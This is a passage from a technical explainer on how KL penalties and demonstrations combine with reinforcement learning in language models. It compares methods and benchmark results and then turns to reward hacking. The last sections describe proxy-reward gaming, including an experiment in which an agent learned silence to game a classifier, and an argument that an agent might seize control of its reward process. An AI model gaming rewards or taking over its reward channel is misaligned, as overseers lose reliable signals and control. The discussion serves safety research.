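In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put an explicit reverse-KL penalty on each word. Their reference policy was a language model trained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations. These are demonstrations in a loose sense, since the people talking are not necessarily good at holding a stranger's interest.

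The method, called KL-control, gives the agent the following reward for choosing word a after the text s:

r(s, a)/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s).

Here p is the reference model and π is the learned policy. Multiplying the expression by c gives the usual reward with a reverse-KL penalty, so c is the penalty weight λ. The −log π term favours variety, which matters because dialogue systems easily end up repeating a few stock replies.

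Two probabilities are enough to calculate the penalty for one word. Suppose that the reference model gives "wonderful" a probability of 0.02 at some point in a reply, and training has raised it to 0.10. If the agent chooses it, the unweighted penalty is

log(0.10/0.02) = log 5 = 1.61.

With λ = 0.1, this lowers the reward by 0.16 points. Ten such words in one reply would lower it by 1.6 points, so using them that often is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by at least that much in other ways.

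The penalty for a single word can also be negative. If the combined probability of all the other words has fallen from 0.98 to 0.90, and each has become less likely in the same proportion, choosing any of them gives log(0.90/0.98), or −0.085, which is a small bonus. The average over the agent's choices is 0.10 × 1.61 − 0.90 × 0.085, or about 0.084. This is the KL divergence at this point in the text, which is never negative.

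Jaques and colleagues trained the agent offline on 14,232 recorded exchanges between users and more than 40 earlier dialogue models. Most of the reward came from signs that users were enjoying themselves, such as positive sentiment, long conversations and the number of times they typed "ha". The agent also earned a reward for asking questions.

Without KL-control, Q-learning easily collected that last reward by producing a question in every turn and filling each reply to the limit of 30 words or word pieces with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With KL-control, the replies were more plausible and became noticeably polite and cheerful.

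Ninety people chatted with the systems and rated them on five qualities, each on a seven-point scale. KL-control raised the average fluency rating from 2.4 to 3.2 and the total across all five qualities from 11.9 to 14.0. Taken together, the versions with KL-control scored significantly higher than those without it.

In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues report that the trained agents drew more positive reactions than the reference model but did not get better quality ratings. Reinforcement learning without the penalty had made the conversations worse, and the penalty prevented much of that damage. Jaques and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in ratings to rewards that capture only part of what makes a conversation good. Their follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), kept the penalty and found significant improvements in ratings from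 80 users, though over other offline reinforcement learning methods rather than the reference model.

### From conversation models to chat assistants

OpenAI's InstructGPT applied a similar penalty to a much larger model, with a different reward and reference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the procedure, a form of RLHF. The reference was a clone made by fine-tuning GPT-3, a language model trained to predict general text, on answers people had written to show how an assistant should respond. PPO then trained the assistant to raise its score from a reward model fitted to human judgements.

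Training started from the clone, which was also the reference policy. Jaques and colleagues had kept their agent close to how people talk in general, whereas InstructGPT was kept close to how people demonstrated the task itself. The researchers added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, in which its scores rise without the answers getting better.

For a prompt x and an answer y, the full objective is to maximise

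average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of [ log π(text) ].

The first average is over prompts and the model's own answers, and the second is over text from GPT-3's original training data. π_SFT is the clone, β is the penalty weight (previously written λ), and γ is the weight of the second term, not a discount factor. The logarithm for a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, the words or word pieces that the model writes one at a time. "Wonderful" would therefore add 1.61β to the penalty, as it added 1.61λ under KL-control. The reward model gives one score for the complete answer, but the penalty applies at every token.

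The γ term addresses a different problem, which is that reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard language tests. The researchers mixed in updates on the original training data to repair this. They call the version with these updates PPO-ptx, and it is the one usually called InstructGPT. The version they call PPO sets γ to zero and keeps the KL penalty.

The two terms act on different text. The KL penalty compares probabilities only on answers the model writes to its training prompts, so it gives little direct protection to skills that those prompts don't exercise. It also can't restore anything that supervised fine-tuning had already damaged, because the damaged model is the reference. The γ term is a likelihood penalty on general text, similar in form to the one Su and colleagues used, but its examples reflect what the model could do before it was trained as an assistant.

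The researchers also found that the clone's predictions on held-out answers started to get worse after one pass through the demonstrations, but further passes still improved its reward-model scores and people's ratings of its answers. The model that best predicted what the demonstrators would write was therefore not the best reference for an assistant.

*OpenRLHF* (2024), which presents a software framework for such training, describes this procedure as the classic way to train large language models. The procedure treats each prompt and answer as a complete episode, so the reward doesn't depend on how the user replies. In Jaques and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, most of the reward came from how users replied.

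## How do newer methods combine demonstrations and reward in language models?

In InstructGPT, the reward came from a model fitted to human judgements. Mathematics and programming allow a simpler kind of reward, because a short program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed that training on such checkable rewards can greatly improve a language model's reasoning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage recipe that has become standard since those models. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce worked solutions, and reinforcement learning then rewards the model's own solutions when the final answer is right. The worked solutions, which serve as the expert demonstrations, usually come from a stronger language model.

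This recipe stops using the supervised loss as soon as reinforcement learning starts. Since 2025, researchers have proposed many ways to keep using demonstrations for longer.

### What each stage lacks

The usual algorithm for the second stage is GRPO (group-relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight, and a checker gives each one a reward r. The advantage of answer k is

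A_k = (r_k − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage, lowers it for the rest, and limits the size of each change. The group average replaces the critic that an actor-critic algorithm would need. If two of eight answers are right and receive a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. So reinforcement learning makes no progress on the hardest problems, where a demonstration would help most.

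GRPO's objective often includes a reverse-KL penalty toward a reference model, but many newer methods leave it out. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) omit it in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* to avoid restricting the model's performance. Without that penalty, demonstrations serve only as a starting point for the second stage of the recipe.

It can be hard to know when to switch from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, because a model's accuracy can both fall and rise during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already had its own style of answering, on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems fell during the first few passes through the data, rose above its starting level, and then slipped again. They explain that DeepSeek-R1's style first disrupts the model's own, then the model adapts to it, and finally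 the model overfits.

Supervised fine-tuning works worse after reinforcement learning than before it. In an early experiment in *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 49.4% on five mathematics benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning afterwards lowered this to 37.4%, while fine-tuning before reinforcement learning gave 52.5%. Adding a KL penalty to the late supervised stage recovered only about one point.

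### One loss for both signals

The most direct alternative is to optimise both losses together. CHORD, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, minimises

(1 − μ) · (GRPO loss) + μ · (average negative log-probability of the expert's tokens).

Dividing the loss by 1 − μ gives the reinforcement learning loss plus a demonstration-likelihood penalty with weight λ = μ/(1 − μ). This weight is 1 at μ = 0.5 and 0.11 at μ = 0.1. The two-stage recipe is the special case in which μ starts at 1 and jumps to 0. CHORD lowers μ gradually, much as DAPG shrinks its demonstration weight when training robot hands.

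With the schedule alone, the model still fully adopted the expert's long-winded style. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the loss on each expert token by p(1 − p), where p is the model's current probability for that token.

This weight changes how strongly training pushes up the score of the expert's token, which is the number the network assigns to the token before converting scores into probabilities. Under the ordinary loss, the strength of this push is 1 − p. If the weight is treated as fixed during each update, the strength becomes p(1 − p)².

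| Probability of the expert's token | Weight p(1 − p) | Ordinary force | Weighted force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

An ordinary likelihood penalty pushes hardest on the expert tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, p. CHORD's version pushes hardest when p is one third and hardly at all when p is near zero, so it does little to correct a model that has drifted far from the expert at some point in a solution. Zhang and colleagues intended this, because very unlikely tokens disrupt the model most. They had also considered weighting by p alone, a common correction for text that another model wrote. That kept training stable but made the model overconfident, because it mostly reinforced tokens that were already likely.

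CHORD was tested on mathematics, with 5,000 demonstrations and 20,000 further problems for reinforcement learning, and on calling software tools, with 500 demonstrations and 5,000 problems. The tool-calling test used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In the reported results, CHORD beat the two-stage recipe, and the decaying schedule alone also improved notably on it.

SRFT, by Fu and colleagues, sets the weight by how uncertain the model is. The supervised loss has the weight

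0.5 · exp(−H),

where H is the entropy of the model's predictions. A model that is choosing among n equally likely tokens has exp(H) = n, so the weight is 0.5 when it is certain, 0.25 when it hesitates between two tokens and 0.125 when it hesitates among four. It may seem odd to rely less on the expert when the model is unsure. Fu and colleagues' reason is that an uncertain model is more easily disrupted by text unlike its own. A second weight, 0.1 · exp(H), applies to the model's own correct solutions and rises with uncertainty, to stop the model from settling on one way of answering too soon.

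Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, on 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. SRFT averaged about 59% on the five benchmarks, and their two-stage baseline averaged 54.5%. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT averaged 62.5%, compared with the baseline's 54.6%.

When the researchers replaced the supervised weight with a constant of 1, the mathematics average fell by 4 points, which they take as evidence for adapting the weight to uncertainty. However, the adaptive weight cannot exceed 0.5, so the constant at least doubled the weight on the supervised loss. A smaller constant might have worked as well as the adaptive weight.

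Newer methods change how the supervised and reinforcement learning losses are balanced or which parameters receive the supervised updates. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys several of them. AMFT learns the balance between the two losses during training, and RED adjusts it based on entropy. BRIDGE applies supervised updates only to adapters, small modules added to the network, so that these updates don't directly change the weights that reinforcement learning trains.

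### Expert solutions among the model's own

LUFFY, from *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), adds expert solutions to the GRPO group. Suppose a group contains seven of the model's answers and one correct expert solution. If the model's answers are all wrong, the expert's solution has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38, so the model learns strongly from the expert on a problem where it would otherwise have learned nothing. The expert's advantage falls to 0.38 if six of the model's seven answers are right, and to zero if all seven are.

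The demonstrations thus lose influence on each problem as the model learns to solve it, without a preset schedule. The Q-filter that Nair and colleagues used with their robot arm had a similar purpose, but it relied on a critic's estimates, whereas LUFFY compares rewards from actual attempts.

During LUFFY training, the model's answers first grew longer, toward the length of the expert's, and its own attempts became more prominent later. Its predictions also stayed more varied than under ordinary reinforcement learning. At the 7-billion-parameter scale, the gain over the two-stage recipe was small: in Fu and colleagues' tests, LUFFY averaged 55.5% on mathematics, compared with 54.5% for the two-stage recipe.

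Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and has it write the rest. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) reports that these hints let a model solve problems that reinforcement learning alone could not teach it. The hints help because the model starts closer to the reward. Nair and colleagues' arm built taller towers for a similar reason when some episodes began partway through a demonstration. The Prefix-RFT experiments mostly use tasks with reliable checks, including some code generation. TRAPO, another method in the survey by Yu and colleagues, chooses the prefix length adaptively and applies the supervised loss to the prefix and reinforcement learning to the continuation.

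### Supervised training only where the model fails

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, start from the problem that supervised fine-tuning damages skills learned from reward. They found that supervised fine-tuning changes a network's parameters far more than reinforcement learning does, and that much of the change is unnecessary. When they discarded a random half of each model's parameter changes after training, average accuracy fell from 29.3% to 28.4% for the supervised model and from 35.5% to 29.9% for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

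Their method, MIFO, alternates between the two kinds of training and limits the supervised part in three ways:

1. It collects only problems that the model usually fails during reinforcement learning, and pairs them with correct solutions by an expert.
2. It applies the supervised loss only to the tokens in each solution where the model is most uncertain.
3. It freezes the parameters that reinforcement learning changed most, then releases them for the next round of reinforcement learning.

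MIFO's freezing protects what the model learned from reward while it trains on demonstrations, whereas the penalties in robotics and games mostly do the reverse.

SRFT weakens the whole supervised loss when the model is uncertain, while MIFO concentrates the loss on uncertain tokens. The two rules are compatible in principle, since one depends on the model's overall uncertainty and the other on its uncertainty at particular tokens. But papers report improvements with both, which suggests that researchers don't yet know which feature of these loss weights matters.

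The training problems came from the same set of 46,000. The average below covers five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32.6% | 48.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.0% | 45.5% |
| Two-stage recipe | 33.5% | 49.3% |
| LUFFY | 38.4% | 49.7% |
| SRFT | not available | 54.1% |
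| MIFO | 40.0% | 54.3% |

MIFO needed only 1.5% of SRFT's supervised data and about a fifth of its reinforcement learning data. Its answers averaged 1,067 tokens, compared with 10,832 for the two-stage model. In the smaller model, plain alternation scored 34.0% and the full method scored 40.0%. Adding only the selection of uncertain tokens raised the score to 39.2%, and adding only parameter freezing raised it to 38.4%, so either one gives most of the gain.

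### Rewarding steps that resemble the expert's

When a model almost never reaches a correct answer, it learns almost nothing from a reward for the final answer. Copying a long solution word for word may not help either. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses the demonstration as a source of reward.

They divide an expert's solution into steps. The model sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, writes its own private reasoning, and then proposes the next step. The reward is

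2M / T,

where M is the amount of text in matching blocks and T is the combined length of the two versions of the step. If the expert's step has 90 characters, the model's has 110, and 60 of them match, the reward is 120/200, or 0.6. An answer in the wrong format earns −1. Only the step counts, so the model can reason in its own way as long as it arrives at something similar. GRPO then trains on this reward as usual.

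Training again started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used 1,000 difficult problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The scores are averages over competition problems and university-level science questions.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on final solutions | 16.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 24.5% |
| The two in sequence | 17.4% |
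| Step similarity | 27.6% |
| Step similarity, then correct answers | 28.3% |

The gain is 11 points over the two-stage recipe but under 4 points over the untrained model. The recipe scored lower than the untrained model because supervised fine-tuning worked badly with so little data, and this accounts for most of the 11-point difference.

Part of the improvement also depends on a filter that discards problems on which all of the model's attempts earn nearly the same reward. Without the filter, step similarity scored 24.7%, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, which had a comparable filter. Comparing the whole solution with the expert's, instead of comparing step by step, gave 25.9%.

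Deng and colleagues also trained a model to fix software bugs, using 5,000 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. Given the right files, their model fixed 14.8% of the bugs in a standard test, compared with 8.4% for SWE-Gym-7B, a supervised model built on the same base. They call the comparison direct and fair, but SWE-Gym-7B dates from 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet existed, so it must have learned from other demonstrations. The difference could therefore come from the data as well as the method.

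The method shares a limitation with behaviour cloning. Every exercise starts from the expert's earlier steps, so the similarity reward doesn't train the model to recover from its own mistakes. The model has to learn that in the next stage, from the reward for correct answers.

### A teacher in place of a fixed record

On-policy distillation addresses this gap by having a teacher model assess the student's own answers. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token of an answer. Training then lowers a divergence between the two models, commonly the same reverse KL that KL-control penalises at each token, with the teacher as the reference policy.

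*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) credits the MiniLLM method with introducing this approach, to reduce the mismatch between the text a student trains on and the text it later has to continue. For much the same reason, DAgger corrected a learner on the states it reached. Both methods need the expert to remain available. A file of the teacher's solutions is not enough, because it lacks the teacher's probabilities for sentences that only the student would write.

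This training uses no separate reward, so a student that fully minimises the divergence copies the teacher, including its faults. To do better than the teacher, the student also needs a reward for correct answers.

### Where a penalty survives

The newer designs give demonstrations different kinds of authority, even though their papers often describe them in similar terms, as combining imitation with exploration.

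| Design | How the demonstrations act | Does departing from them carry a cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage recipe | As a starting point | Only if the second stage keeps a KL penalty toward the fine-tuned model |
| CHORD | Through a supervised loss in every update | Yes, but the cost shrinks during training and exerts little pull on very unlikely tokens |
| SRFT | Through a supervised loss and as members of the GRPO group | Yes, with a weight that falls as the model becomes less certain |
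| LUFFY | As members of the GRPO group | No standing cost; expert solutions lose influence as the model succeeds |
| Prefix-RFT | As the opening of a solution | No standing cost; the result of the whole solution determines how much the opening counts |
| MIFO | Through a supervised loss between rounds of reinforcement learning | Only on problems the model usually fails |
| Step similarity | As the source of the reward | Yes, a less similar step earns less |
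| On-policy distillation | Not used; a live teacher replaces them | Yes, for departing from the teacher |

None of the supervised losses in the table has the kind of guarantee that *Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves for a fixed reverse-KL penalty. That proof requires a constant weight and a penalty measured on the learner's own behaviour, whereas CHORD and SRFT change the weight during training and measure the loss on the expert's text.

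### Were the comparisons fair?

The LUFFY, SRFT, Prefix-RFT and MIFO papers all claimed to improve on the two-stage recipe, and all used the same 46,000 training problems. Limozin and colleagues found that mistakes in the recipe's supervised stage had put it at a disadvantage in these comparisons.

The larger mistake was in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large networks. To save memory, training software often splits a batch of examples into parts and adds up their gradients. With one memory-saving option switched on, only the first part's gradient reached the optimiser, so a model trained on batches split into eight equal parts learned from only one eighth of each batch.

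The second mistake was in how some training software averaged the loss. Suppose one part of a batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct average is 1.1, but the software would average the two averages and get 1.5. This gave the tokens in short solutions too much weight.

Correcting both mistakes raised the supervised model's average from 48.3% to 54.0% on six benchmarks. The larger mistake had weakened only the supervised model, because the combined methods ran on different software that it didn't affect. SRFT's baseline also used a learning rate ten times lower than the one in the LUFFY experiments and batches twice as large. Limozin and colleagues found that these settings lowered its score by about 5.5 points.

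They then ran the corrected recipe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared it with the other papers' published scores. Another method, HPT, switches between the two losses according to how often the model succeeds.

| Method | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three tests outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected supervised fine-tuning | 52.2% | 52.4% |
| Corrected two-stage recipe | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| SRFT | 53.2% | 62.5% |
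| HPT | 52.7% | 59.0% |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8% | 58.4% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% |

The old recipe beats every newer method in the table by at least 3.8 points on mathematics. SRFT still leads by 2.6 points outside mathematics, so the correction doesn't remove all of its advantage.

Extra compute doesn't explain the result either. A shortened version of the recipe, with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, still beat the combined methods on mathematics while using less computation in total. After proper supervised training, the model already solves many problems, so reinforcement learning can reward correct answers from the first step.

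The difference was much larger with Llama-3.1-8B, a general model whose original training included little mathematics. The corrected recipe averaged 43.7%, and the best combined method averaged 21.5%. Supervised training brought the model to about 60% reward before reinforcement learning began, while the combined methods started near zero and improved slowly.

Limozin and colleagues left MIFO out of their comparison because its paper reports a different set of benchmarks. But their own tests include all six of those benchmarks, where the corrected recipe averages 58.9%, compared with 54.3% for MIFO and 49.3% for the two-stage baseline as reported by Yuan and colleagues. Testing procedures may differ between the two papers, but a gap of nearly ten points between two versions of the same baseline makes MIFO's reported gain hard to rely on. Its reductions in data use and answer length are less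 affected.

The correction has limits. Most of the competing methods' scores come from their original papers, and LUFFY scored 46.3% when Limozin and colleagues reran it once, compared with the published 50.1%. They didn't test CHORD or the step-similarity method, which used other models and data, so those results may hold up, especially where demonstrations are few or the model already has a settled style. All the scores come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

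### Does supervised fine-tuning help or harm?

The survey by Yu and colleagues lists many other doubts about supervised fine-tuning. One widely cited study concluded that supervised fine-tuning leads models to memorise, while reinforcement learning helps them generalise. Another improved a model's reasoning by fine-tuning it on only ten examples with corrupted content, which suggests that the model learned the format of a reasoned answer more than how to reason. Some researchers also found that supervised training made later reinforcement learning less effective in models that take images as well as text.

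*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) tested the last claim on four models that answer mathematical questions about pictures. The data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning came from the same collection of problems.

| Model | Before training | Supervised | GRPO | Supervised, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 34.7% |
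| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 55.2% |

Supervised training beat GRPO on the three weaker models and did slightly worse on the strongest. Supervised training followed by GRPO beat GRPO alone on all four, but by only one point on the strongest. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, the benefit of supervised training first fell from 7 points on the weakest model to nothing on the strongest. This pattern fits how GRPO works, since a weak model's attempts are often all wrong, which leaves GRPO with no signal. It may also explain why researchers who start from strong models see little use for demonstrations.

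In the same experiments, supervised training on 2,000 examples could match reinforcement learning on 20,000 problems. But comparing by number of examples favours supervised training, because each supervised example contains a full solution, often from a larger model, whereas reinforcement learning receives only the final answer. In some runs, GRPO's reward kept rising while accuracy on the benchmarks fell.

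According to the survey, a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning may need many passes through the data, and its performance on unfamiliar tasks can dip before it recovers. When reinforcement learning follows, earlier versions of the supervised model tend to be better starting points than the final one, so the version with the best score is not necessarily the best one to continue from.

Evidence is mixed on whether supervised training or reinforcement learning carries over better to new problems. In the experiments with pictures, Yu and colleagues found that supervised training carried over to text-only tests better than GRPO did, although they warn that training on solutions very unlike the model's own can severely damage this transfer. Woodward and colleagues found that reinforcement learning carried over better in physics. They built more than 2,500 quantum field theory problems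 with answers that a program could check, then trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model either with reinforcement learning or on a larger model's correct solutions. Both kinds of training improved the model on every set of problems. The supervised gains were mostly on artificial problems like those in the training data, while reinforcement learning did better on problems adapted from human authors and on a separate physics benchmark.

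This doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do without demonstrations, because the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already been fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Their reinforcement learning run was in effect the second stage of the two-stage recipe, and their supervised run repeated the first stage with new material. Limozin and colleagues likewise found that adding reinforcement learning to the corrected supervised model raised scores by 4.8 points on mathematics and 7.5 points on tests outside mathematics.

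## Does staying close to demonstrations prevent reward hacking?

Checkable rewards for mathematics are close to what the designers want, but most rewards are only proxies for it. For example, a website may reward its recommendation system for clicks because it can't measure satisfaction. Reward hacking means increasing the proxy in ways that make the intended outcome worse.

The penalty for departing from demonstrations mainly reduces how much practice the agent needs when the reward is correct. It is also supposed to guard against a faulty reward by keeping the agent near behaviour that people already trust.

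### Keeping rare outcomes rare

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) set out the case for the penalty before criticising it. If a trusted policy hardly ever causes some disaster, an agent whose reverse-KL divergence from that policy is small enough will also hardly ever cause it, even if the proxy reward favours doing so.

The definition of KL divergence shows how close is close enough. Suppose the reference policy causes a bad outcome in one episode out of a million. An agent that causes it with probability p has a divergence from the reference policy, over the whole episode, of at least about

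p · log(p / 0.000001) + (1 − p) · log(1 − p).

Setting this equal to a limit gives the highest probability that the limit allows. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.

| Limit on KL divergence | Highest probability of the bad outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% |
| 10 nats | 76% |

Only a very tight limit on KL divergence from the demonstrations keeps reward hacking rare. KL divergence is an average over the agent's own behaviour, so even a large departure from the demonstrations adds little to it if it happens in only a few episodes.

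A fixed penalty weight λ protects in a different way, by limiting how much training can raise an action's probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the one-step solution multiplies the reference probability of any action by at most exp(1/λ). This limit is 2.7 at λ = 1 but about 22,000 at λ = 0.1, which is enough to raise a probability of one in a million to about 2%.

Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter rule called quantilisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser ranks actions by estimated value, then picks at random from the top share q of the reference policy's behaviour. With q = 0.1 and a courier as the reference, it picks from the best-scoring tenth of the courier's usual routes.

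The quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the courier, so with q = 0.1 the probability of the one-in-a-million outcome rises to at most one in 100,000. The expected harm is at most ten times the courier's. The quantiliser's KL divergence from the courier is log 10, or about 2.3 nats, but a KL limit of the same size would allow the bad outcome in 20% of episodes. Limiting every probability ratio is therefore much safer than limiting the average log ratio.

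According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers*, quantilization suits designers who can specify a safe policy but know nothing about the costs of other behaviour, except that they are never negative. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to tasks with many steps by adding a penalty to the reward, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the resulting policy.

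The best-known measurements of reward hacking in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. As Cohen and colleagues describe the study, it used a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that agreed closely on the reference policy's typical behaviour. The researchers optimised the proxy, sometimes with a KL penalty, and measured how far optimisation had gone by the divergence from the reference policy. As the divergence grew, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly in a parabola. A moderate departure from the reference policy therefore helped, but designers can only find the peak if they can measure the real reward.

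### An imitator is not the person it imitates

These arguments assume that the penalty compares the agent with the trusted policy itself. But often the trusted policy is a person, and the penalty compares the agent with a model trained to imitate that person.

Cohen and colleagues use a coin to show that an agent can match a clone of a person and still do something the person never does. Suppose the person never plays heads, but the clone gives heads a probability of 0.5%. The clone is still very accurate, with KL(person ‖ clone) of only about 0.005. An agent that copies the clone exactly incurs no penalty, but it plays heads about once in 200 turns, so KL(agent ‖ person) is infinite. Cloning keeps KL(person ‖ clone) small and the penalty keeps KL(agent ‖ clone) small, but together they don't limit KL(agent ‖ person).

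An occasional head may be harmless, but the main theorem concerns an agent that seeks out behaviour the clone has failed to rule out. The clone is an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the person. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so simple programs count for more, and it lowers the weight of programs that predict badly. No real computer could run this procedure, known as Solomonoff induction.

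Suppose the imitator has years of records of a courier, and then it snows for the first time. For every program that has predicted the courier well, a slightly longer one behaves identically until the first snow and afterwards does whatever earns the most reward. The longer program only needs extra instructions for recognising snow, computing the reward and searching for a policy that earns it. Both programs fit the records equally well, so the imitator can't use the records to tell them apart.

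If those instructions take Δ bits, the imitator must give the reward-seeking behaviour a combined weight of at least 2^−Δ. An agent that adopts this behaviour has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. For Δ = 20, this bound is about 14 nats.

The agent incurs this KL penalty only once, however long the task lasts and however firmly the real courier would refuse to behave that way. It can also imitate faithfully until something unprecedented happens and use its KL budget then. More demonstrations help only because they already include the simplest events, so the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

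The theorem matters most if obtaining nearly maximal reward is itself dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that it could be, because a capable agent might best secure its reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it.

Rudner and colleagues proposed correcting overconfident clones by making them less certain away from the demonstrations. This helps if the reward is right, but it gives the agent more room to exploit a faulty one.

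Cohen and colleagues looked for the predicted behaviour in a language model. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and earned reward when a small classifier rated the student's replies as positive. Mixtral, an openly available language model, wrote the student's replies and served as the reference policy. They first tried a fixed penalty per token, but either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a policy that kept its total KL divergence from the reference policy over a 256-token conversation within a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

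At a KL divergence of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier scored this silence as neutral (0.5 out of 1). Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, because Mixtral gives further silence a high probability once the pattern is established. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. At 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently.

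GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred conversations with the untrained Mixtral as the teacher to those with the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons, and to those with the 20-nat agent in 89%. These results come from three runs at each budget. The researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run, in which the agent had learned to earn much less reward.

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversation without raising the total KL budget. This halved the average KL allowance per token, but the agent with a 10-nat budget was silent in about the same share of its turns, and the agent with a 20-nat budget was silent in a larger share. They therefore advise designers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

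Whether 10 nats is a tight limit is debatable, since it lets an agent always do something that the reference policy does in about one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think that teachers who repeatedly ignore a student are rarer than that in real data, so the agent is probably further from people than from Mixtral. But by the earlier calculation, a 10-nat limit would give little protection even if the reference policy were a perfect copy of a person. The experiment doesn't show what happens with a limit of a tenth of a nat.

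Cohen and colleagues also list the gaps between their experiment and the theorem. Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator. Staying silent is simple, but not because it is the best way to earn this reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm that reward-maximising policies tend to be simple. They consider today's systems too weak to show the exact failure the theory predicts.

They don't recommend replacing KL with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions that are best for the proxy reward would gain probability, even if the reference policy were perfect.

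Their remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of the most credible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose the courier can take either the main road or a shortcut through a park, and three credible models give the shortcut probabilities of 0, 0.02 and 0.1. The imitator gives the shortcut a probability of 0 and the main road 0.9. With the remaining probability of 0.1, it asks the courier for help.

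If the set contains the correct model, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. KL(agent ‖ person) is then no larger than KL(agent ‖ imitator), so an agent that stays within a KL limit around the imitator also stays within that limit around the person. The probability of asking for help also approaches zero, because the sum of its cubes over unlimited time is finite.

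No one can yet run this imitator at scale, and Cohen and colleagues call approximating it an open problem. A group of separately trained networks might approximate the set of models, but the researchers hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. The method also needs people who can answer questions, and it may limit an agent that could do far better than people.

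### When the reward makes enormous errors

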